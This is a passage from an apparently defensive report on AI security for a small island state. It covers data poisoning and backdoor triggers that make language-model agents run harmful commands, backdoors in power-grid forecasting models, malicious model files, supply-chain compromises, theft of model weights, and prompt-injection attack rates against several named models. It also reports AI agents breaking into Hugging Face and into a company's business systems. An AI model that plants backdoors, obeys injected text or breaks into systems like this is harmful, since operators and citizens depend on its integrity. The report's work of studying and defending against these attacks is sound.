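|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For these figures, the researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the harmful command. An agent that obeyed on only 8% of attempts, independently each time, would score about 93%. This is a reasonable measure for an agent that meets the trigger often, but the score can be much higher than the share of attempts on which the agent obeyed.

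General tests did not reveal the poisoning. After their initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on these tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The most effective poison also looked harmless. It consisted of documents, such as technical notes, that stated as fact which command belonged with the trigger. At the largest model size, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time with these documents, compared with 3.2% with imitation conversations that showed an assistant obeying the trigger.

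This experiment used far more poisoned documents than the earlier one, roughly 500,000 at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. When the researchers cut this to 2,500, the attack using rare characters succeeded 1.4% of the time, in a single training run. They did not report testing the more dangerous file-path trigger with so few documents. Nobody has therefore shown that 250 documents are enough to make an agent run harmful commands, though success rose with model size and the largest model tested here had only 4 billion parameters.

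Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that fine-tuning models to follow instructions removed more of the effect of poisoned data in larger models. They added posts to public discussions in the training text to make models prefer one name over another. At the highest dose of these posts, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured name 74% of the time, compared with 55% for a clean model. About 40% of this effect remained after fine-tuning, compared with less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

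The difference may come from what the attackers tried to teach. Fine-tuning on clean examples gives a model many chances to unlearn a general preference, but those examples may never contain the trigger, so they may never correct the model's response to it. Both experiments used small models, so neither establishes how well poisoning survives in a leading one.

Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later allowed users to get around the model's safeguards. R1 is an open-weight model of the kind a small state might download.

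### Falsified readings in power and water forecasting

Forecasting models are trained on much less data than language models, so an attacker may control a larger share of it. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor for models that forecast local resources such as solar power. They simulated three tasks that depend on these forecasts, each on four standard test networks. The table compares the results with the best an operator could have achieved with perfect knowledge.

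| Job | Shortfall with a normal model | Shortfall with the backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling voltage and reducing losses | 11% | 87% |
| Scheduling storage and power purchases at least cost | 1.3% | 18.5% |
| Both jobs together, with electric-car charging | 3.1% | 27.8% |

In one example, the backdoored model predicted too much solar power. The network's battery did not charge enough beforehand, so the operator had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt car charging. The model was nearly as accurate as a normal one when the trigger was absent. But the attacker needs access twice, first to poison the training data and later to place the trigger in the live readings.

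Homaei, González Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Digital Twins*, studied a model that predicts consumption in a Spanish water network. They falsified the data the model received in use, not its training data. Shifting each input by no more than 1% of its range raised the average error from about 26% to over 35%. They needed full knowledge of the model to choose the shifts, so a thief who copied its weights could use them to prepare such an attack. Because the model's average error was already about 26%, operators could also mistake the effects of falsified data for ordinary inaccuracy.

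*Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes an experiment closer to the island's case, in which researchers altered past demand, past temperatures or both in the data used to train a demand forecast. All three attacks worked, even with detectors in place. A power company that guards only its meter readings would therefore still be exposed to attacks through temperature data.

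### Files that run code when opened

A downloaded model can also contain malicious code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. Some file formats, including the pickle format common in Python programs, store instructions for rebuilding the model along with its weights, and the computer follows these instructions when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that steals passwords, and it will run with the permissions of whoever opens the file, even if they only want to test the model.

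Safer formats, such as safetensors, store only the weights and simple labels. The joint guidance advises operators to use such formats wherever possible and says they rarely have significant drawbacks. Operators can also set their software to load only weights. But a file may come with a separate installation script, which can carry the same malicious code. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights for another program to reassemble later.

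None of this removes a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights. A file in a safe format can be harmless to open and still contain a model that gives dangerous answers.

Most organisations get open-weight models from a few sharing sites. AI agents broke into the best known, Hugging Face, in July 2026. The agencies cite 2025 research that found people were still uploading malicious model files to popular sites without security checks flagging them. The agencies advise operators to treat everything from the web as untrusted, even though a reputable source lowers the risk.

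Relying on the same sources also exposes seemingly unrelated operators to the same risks. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run an AI system, from data and weights to software libraries and cloud services. If several ministries or neighbouring countries download the same altered model, one hidden change can affect them all, which makes a poisoned model a possible source of common-cause failure.

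### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

In March 2026, criminals compromised LiteLLM, a popular Python package, to steal credentials for AI services. LiteLLM gives applications a single way to reach many language models. The island's helpdesk would need a program like this to switch between two providers, and the program would hold the credentials for both. Protecting the helpdesk against the loss of one provider therefore adds another dependency.

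On 24 March a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. The versions contained a program that stole credentials and another that could install more malware, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. The group had a stolen token, a credential that let it publish under LiteLLM's name.

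According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the first malicious version appeared at 10:39 UTC and the second at 10:52. Researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, because a mistake in the malware made it copy itself until their computer crashed. Less than an hour later, the attackers flooded the public discussion of the problem with spam and used stolen accounts to mark the discussion as closed.

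Discovering the malware took 69 minutes, and might have taken much longer if it had worked properly. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines. These figures measure exposure and do not show how many organisations the thieves later stole from.

The attackers added malicious code to LiteLLM's finished packages but left its public source code unchanged, as VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* explains. An engineer would have found nothing wrong in the source, and could have avoided the attack by building the package from it. A simpler precaution for a team of three is to wait a week before installing routine updates, with exceptions for urgent security fixes.

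### What signatures and records can establish

A signature proves where a file came from but, as the agencies point out, does not cover changes made before publication. If poisoned web pages gave a model a backdoor during training, its developer may sign it without knowing, and every later signature check will pass. An attacker who steals a publisher's credential causes a similar problem, because the packages they upload carry the publisher's real name.

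Signatures are more useful when developers sign and keep checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Investigators can then trace when a backdoor first appeared, but only after someone has found its trigger. They test the middle checkpoint, narrow the search to the half of training in which the backdoor appeared, and repeat. With 16 checkpoints, this takes four tests. Investigators can use the signatures to check that nobody altered the checkpoints after signing.

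Provenance records, which list where data came from and who changed them, are also useful mainly after an intrusion is discovered. Suppose the island learns in June that an intruder was inside the metering system from February to April. Good records would let the power company remove the data from those three months and retrain, instead of having to suspect all its data. The agencies note that developers are still working on ways to record every change to a dataset since its creation.

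### Finding and removing a backdoor

Quarantine means keeping outside data and models on an isolated computer until staff have tested them. This protects the rest of the network from files that run code. Automated scans may catch crude tampering, but they are weaker against poison written as ordinary prose. If an attacker plants 5,000 documents and a filter removes 95% of them, 250 remain, which is as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor.

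How well detectors spot falsified power data depends heavily on how the attacker behaves. In *Cyber-resilient machine learning framework for accurate individual load forecasting and anomaly detection*, Tayseer, Talaat and colleagues (2025) falsified half of five months of readings from 2,089 smart meters in Egypt, and their detector was 99.3% accurate. Chen and colleagues tried two other detectors on their own poisoned data, and these scored 0.504 and 0.505 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

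The Egyptian study simulated attacks that scaled readings, ramped them up or down, or made them random. Chen and colleagues shaped their false data to resemble real patterns and kept the changes small. A detector that scores well against obvious attacks may therefore still miss careful ones. Even the successful detector wrongly flagged about 1.4% of normal cases in the mixed data. At that rate, checking each of the island's 150,000 meters once a day would give staff about 2,100 false alarms daily.

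An operator can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. The agencies suggest compression, fine-tuning and pruning, which deletes some of the weights, though all three often make the model less accurate. Fine-tuning also does not reliably remove backdoors. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter agents on clean data, the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.0% of requests after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

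The surest remedy is to retrain the model from trusted data. The island can do this with its forecasting model, which is small enough to retrain every month anyway, but not with a downloaded language model, because it has neither the original data nor the computers. The agency has to rely instead on choosing a developer that documents its data and on limiting what the language model can do. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, since the attack needs a command whatever the trigger is. This check would not stop harmful advice, which contains no command to block.

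### When one metering company supplies most of the data

The NSA's May 2025 guidance on AI data treats the data supply chain as one of three main risks, whether the data are crowdsourced or carefully curated, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). On a small island, that supply chain may consist of one company. Suppose the power company pays a contractor to read 120,000 of its 150,000 meters and reads the rest itself. If all customers use similar amounts, the contractor's meters account for 80% of demand. An intruder who lowers those meters' readings by 12.5% on hot evenings lowers total recorded demand by 10%.

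If five contractors each read a fifth of the meters, an intruder inside one of them would have to halve that contractor's readings to get the same result, which would be much easier to notice. But the island would then have five companies to check. The 2024 review of grid threats makes a similar point about models that many parties train together, where one contaminated party does less damage but attackers have more places to try.

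Concentration also defeats some statistical defences. A program that looks for unusual readings compares each meter with the majority, and here the intruder controls the majority, so the 30,000 accurate meters would look unusual. The contractor also supplies the readings that the model uses each evening, so a single break-in would give an intruder both kinds of access that the backdoor described by Chen and colleagues requires.

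However, the company can check the meter total independently against the output of its generators. The island has no cable to a neighbouring grid, so apart from rooftop solar, all its electricity comes from those generators. Suppose they produce 120 megawatts at the evening peak and 8% is normally lost in the wires. The meters should then add up to about 110 megawatts. If the intruder lowers the total by 10%, they add up to about 99, and the apparent losses jump from 8% to 17%. An engineer could make this comparison in a spreadsheet, without knowing anything about backdoors.

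The company can go further by training the model to predict the generators' output, using meter readings only as supporting information. False readings would then no longer change the answers the model learns. They could still carry a trigger, so the company should also train a second model without the contractor's data and compare the two forecasts every evening. The agencies recommend this kind of comparison but warn that it takes extra resources. For a model of 50 million parameters, the extra computing would be modest.

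An intruder who also reached the generators' instruments could still falsify both sides of the comparison, and small changes could go unnoticed within the normal variation of losses. The company should therefore keep the generator records in the control network, where the contractor has no account, and hold enough spare capacity to meet demand if the forecast is too low.

### Tests that would settle the question

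The most useful evidence would come from blind tests of backdoor detection. One team would plant backdoors in some of a large set of models. A second team would try to identify the altered models without knowing the triggers, the behaviours or how many models had been altered. The organisers would publish the missed backdoors and the false alarms. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading models, and these could provide realistic cases.

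The tests would have to be large. If a detector found all of 20 hidden backdoors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to find about 300 without a miss to bring that limit down to 1%. The results would also apply only to the kinds of backdoor the first team had thought of, so new teams would need to repeat the tests with their own methods.

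Researchers also need to measure how many documents it takes to plant a harmful action in a larger model. They could repeat the agent experiment with the file-path trigger in models well above 4 billion parameters, using 250, 2,500 and 25,000 documents. Each number of documents would need several training runs. If the number required stayed nearly constant as models grew, filtering web data would offer little protection. If it rose with model size, the largest models would be safer than current results suggest.

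A cheaper test would be enough for utilities to start with. A power company could give an outside team a copy of several years of meter readings, and the team would secretly falsify some of them. The company's staff would then train their model on this data and run their usual checks, including the comparison with generator output. A group of small states could use the same team and share the cost.

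## Can model weights be kept from a determined intruder?

The island does not have to keep the weights of every model it uses secret. The rented language model's weights are stored on the foreign provider's computers, so the provider has to protect them. An open-weight model's weights are already public, but an agency that runs one has to use hashes and signatures to check that nobody has altered its copy.

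If an operator trains a model on private records, its weights may reveal some of them. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues repeatedly prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and recovered more than 600 passages that it had memorised from its training text, including names, telephone numbers and email addresses. A thief who has the weights can do the same with no limit on the number of prompts and without leaving a log.

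How much training data an intruder can recover from stolen weights depends on the model and the data. The island's 150,000 meters produce about 2.6 billion readings a year, or roughly 5 gigabytes at two bytes each. The forecasting model's 200 megabytes are too small to hold them all, and retaining one household's habits would do little to improve its predictions of demand for the whole island. A model a hospital has fine-tuned on doctors' notes is more dangerous, because a rare diagnosis can identify a patient in a small population even without a name. The hospital should remove identifying details before training and guard the weights as closely as the notes. It can also limit how far any single record can shift the weights, a method called differential privacy, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

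### How well the leading developers protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, a level not meant to stop leading state agencies. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said that neither fully meets SL3 (Free Press Journal, 2026).

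Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its risk report of August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its protections against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading developer meets that standard. Since SL3 should cover disloyal employees, the gap in insider protection is consistent with a rating just below SL3 and makes the newspaper's report more believable.

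The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gains access, a ban on programs that are not on an approved list, and hourly renewal of logins for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six, so outsiders do not know how well the controls work.

No public evidence shows that a state has stolen either company's weights, and Ynet notes that the Financial Times offered none. TIME's *Exclusive Report* of April 2025 describes an earlier claim from researchers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Officials and data-centre operators had told them that someone had attacked an unnamed leading American company's AI data centre and stolen intellectual property. The researchers also described a form of sabotage that might cost as little as $20,000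 and close a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Sabotage would hurt the island sooner than theft would, because the island's assistant would stop working.

### The companies' replies and the steps they announced

OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to Protothema, Anthropic agreed that defending against states required more investment, and called this defence a national security matter on which government and industry must cooperate.

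Anthropic has also announced specific steps. In a security effort that began in April 2026, it reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that training of the next model would start in January instead of November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists the accompanying changes:

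- highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models
- more than 100 additional employees moved to safety and security projects
- over 18,000 internal security issues found and fixed
- in-house replacements for some outside software

Anthropic told investors in its October share filing that it was delaying training by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody can confirm the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. The delay is probably real, though, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

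It is harder to tell how much safer the weights are. By July 2025 OpenAI already kept much of its technology on isolated computers, restricted what employees could learn about new algorithms, and blocked any internet connection it had not specifically approved, according to Babel's *FT*. OpenAI's reported rating 17 months later was still no higher than SL3. Rosen says stronger protection would require more isolation, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, all of which could slow development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do much more.

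### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In early October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, told Anthropic that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Its researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

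Inc. Russia reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and internal messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's leading models. Anthropic confirmed that the intruders had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, called the finding serious and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

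The outcome is consistent with good separation between office systems and weights, but neither account describes an attempt to reach the weights, so the incident did little to test that separation. A spy would have had no reason to report the intrusion and could have stayed, used the messages to learn which employees had access to the weights, and tried to deceive or recruit them. Both sides also had commercial reasons to present the incident favourably. Cathedral sells security services to US agencies, and Anthropic was about to list its shares.

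### Theft by employees and contractors

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. He took thousands of pages about the chips, networking equipment and software in Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights. While employed at Google, he worked with Chinese technology companies, including one he had founded.

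Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google discovered the uploads only in late December 2023, about 19 months after they began. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Limits on outgoing data would not have stopped Ding, since thousands of pages of text may take up only a few dozen megabytes. Someone stealing a large model's weights would have to move thousands of times as much data. The case therefore shows how easily an insider can take designs and methods, but it is weaker evidence of how easily one could take weights.

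An insider may be able to use a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. A spy could also learn secrets by listening to staff. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* mentions the arrest in October of a person accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room that an executive used.

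### How confidential computing protects weights in use

Disk encryption protects weights only while they are stored. To run the model, the computer has to decrypt them into its memory, where an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, could copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The island's hospital, for example, might want to use it to run its model on a rented machine abroad without letting the cloud company read the weights.

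1. The hospital encrypts the weights before sending them and keeps the decryption key on its own server.
2. The rented machine's processor sets aside a protected area of memory. It encrypts everything in that area with a key that stays inside the chip, so the cloud company's administrators see only scrambled data.
3. The hospital's server sends the machine a new random number. The processor calculates hashes of the software in the protected area, adds the random number and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. This signed report of what the machine is running is called an attestation.
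4. The hospital's server checks the signature, the random number and the hashes. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old report, and the hashes have to match software that the hospital has approved.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read.
6. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts the model. If a separate AI chip does the calculations, that chip has to supply its own attestation and encrypt its link to the processor.

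A provider could use the same method to place its secret model in a data centre on the island without trusting the local staff. In either case, a flaw in the approved software could still expose the weights. The hospital must also update its list of approved hashes whenever the software changes, or its server will not release the key and the model will not start.

### The physical attacks of 2025

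In autumn 2025 university researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the confidential-computing features of Intel and AMD processors. Each used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. One device cost about $50 to build and the others less than $1,000. The researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could get at data the hardware should have protected.

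WireTap and TEE.fail also extracted keys that sign attestations. This is more serious than reading one machine's memory, because an intruder with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. The check in step 4 would pass, and the hospital's server would send the decryption key to the intruder in step 5.

Intel and AMD replied that their designs do not cover physical attacks of this kind, and Intel recommended keeping servers in physically secure buildings. The advice is sensible, but it undermines one of the main reasons to buy the technology, which is to avoid having to trust whoever owns the machine.

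Software updates cannot replace the memory encryption built into processors already in use. Some companies have instead joined an alliance called Proof of Cloud, which links individual processors to data centres with verified locations. A forged attestation from an unlisted machine would fail the check.

Specialists still treat protecting weights as unfinished work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and other fields what AI security most needs. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Confidential computing protects the hospital well against remote intruders and curious administrators, but poorly against a state that can send someone into the building or compel the cloud company to cooperate.

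### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the work of finding good training examples, because the stronger model writes them. The copy is only partial, because it learns mainly from answers on the subjects the rival asked about and may be too small to match the original.

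In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this, saying they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

This is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic again named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the laboratories it accuses, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

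These figures do not measure how much the answers improved the rivals' models. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But Moonshot also does its own research, and the public evidence does not show how much of Kimi K3's performance came from that research and how much from the answers.

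Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, which means training a copy on the model's answers, because a provider has to send out answers to offer a service. Limits on outgoing data do not help much either. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and measurably improves the copy at high-risk tasks such as coding and cyberattacks. At 5,000 words each, 10,000 transcripts would take up only about 300 megabytes.

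Providers can make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic summarises its models' written reasoning before customers see it. For its Fable 5 model, a smaller model also paraphrases the text between an AI agent's actions. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts. Those models gained clearly less skill at coding and cyber tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic says the defences are not yet highly robust against someone trying to get around them.

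Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes easier routes such as distillation. Its defences also have a drawback for customers, because it plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse spread across many requests. If the island's helpdesk sent 2,000 questions a day to such a model, the provider would hold about 60,000 of them at any time.

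### Evidence that a provider can resist a state

The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that a provider's weights are secure, because a state that had stolen a model would try to keep the theft secret. A realistic test attack by an independent team would be stronger evidence. The team would need months, some previously unknown software flaws, and at least one member with an ordinary employee's access. It would also have to test the security of the provider's buildings and suppliers. The provider could create a harmless file as large as the real weights, protect it in the same way, and challenge the team to steal it.

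The provider should publish the rules and results of intrusion tests, including any routes it put off limits. Even if ten independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% per attempt (at the 95% confidence level), and a state attacker can keep trying for years.

Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for such tests second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells this kind of testing. In a smaller test, according to ai.rud.is, an employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. That test did not cover the protection of weights from states.

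Outside inspectors could also work inside the companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that companies are not giving evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Such access also conflicts with security, since every evaluator who has it is another possible insider threat. A company could reduce the risk by letting evaluators inspect settings, logs and test results without giving them permission to copy weights.

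### What a small state can ask for in a contract

The island cannot carry out these tests itself or pay a provider to reach SL5. It can ask for information and for rights that would help after a theft.

| Request | Use to the island | Can the island check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A recent independent security assessment, with the kinds of attacker it covered | Shows whether the provider prepares for states and insiders | Only by relying on the assessor |
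| Notice within 72 hours if someone steals or alters the weights behind the service | Gives staff time to distrust the answers or switch provider | Not until an incident becomes known |
| Attestations from the machines that run the model | Confirm that approved software is running | Yes, automatically |
| A fixed limit on how long the provider keeps questions and answers | Reduces what a later break-in can reveal | Only through an audit |
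| Separate encryption and final deletion of any model trained on the island's data | Protects the records behind that model | Partly, if the island holds the key |
| The right to leave without penalty after a serious breach | Makes it affordable to switch | Yes, in the contract |

The island should press hardest for prompt notice and the right to leave, because these place little burden on the provider unless something goes wrong. A provider may refuse to supply attestations to one small customer because it would have to redesign part of its service. It may also refuse to shorten the time it keeps data from its strongest model. In that case, the agency could use a less capable model with better terms and keep patient records and network diagrams out of the rented service.

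## Can the points where a model is used be closed to intruders?

Contract terms cover the provider's side of a rented model, but the island runs much of the deployment endpoint itself. It decides who may log in, which documents the assistant can search and which tools the assistant can use. Ordinary security work closes many routes through an endpoint. Prompt injection is harder to block because the harmful text can arrive in a document the assistant needs to read.

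### What a question passes through

Suppose a citizen asks the island's helpdesk assistant why a water bill has doubled. A login page checks who the citizen is. A gateway, the program that stands in front of the model, checks how many questions the account has sent and forwards this one. A search program finds relevant passages, such as the current water tariff, and adds them to the question. The serving software then loads the model weights and runs the calculations that produce an answer. The model may use a tool to look up the last two meter readings before it answers. A log records all of these steps.

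| Part | How it can give an intruder access |
|---|---|
| Login | A stolen password or key lets the intruder ask questions as someone else |
| Gateway | A forgotten route around it skips the checks, and it often holds the key to the provider's service |
| Serving software | A flaw may let the intruder run commands on the server |
| Retrieved documents | Planted text can steer the answer |
| Connected tools | A manipulated model can use them on the intruder's behalf |
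| Logs | A copy reveals what people asked, including any passwords they pasted in |

While the agency rents its model, the provider looks after the serving software. If the control room later runs its own open-weight model, the agency will have to look after all six parts.

### A video link that could take over a server

vLLM is open-source software for serving language models. In February 2026 its developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-22778, that let an outsider run commands on a server by sending it a link to a malicious video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, lists every version from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1 as affected. Version 0.14.1 contains the fix. Servers that do not run a video model are safe from this attack.

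The attack combined two weaknesses. Operating systems place a program's data at random positions in memory so that intruders do not know where to find it. When vLLM received an invalid image, its error message revealed one of these positions. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), this cut the number of guesses an intruder needed from 4 billion to about eight. A second weakness, in the software that decodes video, then let the intruder overwrite memory and take control.

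A standard vLLM installation has no login. Even a server that required a key was vulnerable, because one route processed requests before checking the key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw as critical because an attacker needs neither a login nor a mistake by a user. Someone who can run commands on the serving machine can probably copy the weights, read every question and change the answers.

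An agency with a good inventory could find out within minutes whether it ran an affected version. If it could not upgrade the same day, it could switch off the video model. A gateway that requires a login on every route would also have kept out strangers, though not someone with a stolen account. The simplest precaution is to serve a text-only model where nobody needs video.

The agency should expect more flaws of this kind and will need to keep patching its serving software. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists one in which the code for a particular model fetched images and audio without the safety checks that vLLM's developers had added elsewhere. The developers had already published three advisories about the same type of mistake.

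### Stolen keys and servers left open

Programs usually log in to an AI service with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password with no second check. Anyone who copies the key can send requests at the owner's expense. Keys leak through published code, logs and compromised packages such as LiteLLM. AI agents can now find them too. OpenAI (2026) reviewed the break-in its agents carried out at Hugging Face in July and found that they had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

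Some servers accept requests without a key. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. More than 48% advertised that they could call tools, so a stranger might be able to do more than ask questions, though the scan did not show which tools the servers could reach. Probably far fewer were open on any one day, since 36% appeared only once and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

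An exposed server can also leak the keys to other services. In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let anyone read parts of a server's memory, including API keys and other users' conversations. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports Cyera's estimate that about 300,000 servers were exposed to the internet. The fix had been available for about ten weeks when Cyera disclosed the flaw, so owners who installed updates promptly were already safe.

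The island can do most of what is needed cheaply. Someone can scan the agency's internet addresses from outside once a month and close any service that should not be reachable. Each program should have its own key with a spending limit, so that staff can cancel one key without stopping the other programs. Short-lived credentials are better still. A one-year key stolen at a random moment stays valid for another six months on average, compared with about 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. Short lifetimes do not help if the intruder stays on the machine that collects the new credentials.

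### Why a model does not reliably separate instructions from data

Databases once had a similar problem. Websites pasted a visitor's words into a database command, so a visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command first and then insert the visitor's words where the database can treat them only as data.

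Language models don't keep instructions separate from data. The model receives the developer's instructions, the retrieved document and the user's question as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix. Training can make a model more likely to obey the developer than a document, but this is a learned tendency and the document's text can still influence the model.

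Blocking known phrases does not help much, because an intruder can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C recommends treating the model as a helper that anyone can confuse, and using ordinary software to limit what it can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it should consider not using a language model for that job.

### How often the attacks succeed

Defences look much better against a fixed list of attacks than against an attacker who adjusts each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. The original studies reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026)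 found a smaller gap in tests on one small model. The average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% to 41.8% once the attacks could adapt.

People can also attack models successfully. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model also hid what it had done from the user, so a normal-looking answer is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. The participants had advantages that a real intruder may lack, because they could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

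Newer models do better against the attacks collected in such competitions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of them. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, suspected that this low figure reflected weak attacks more than robust models. They built an attacker from 16 AI agents that shared notes and tried up to 320 injections in each of 100 scenarios. Each injection was meant to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's pulse when asked to book a tutor, so a model could not pass simply by recognising something dangerous. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

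| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
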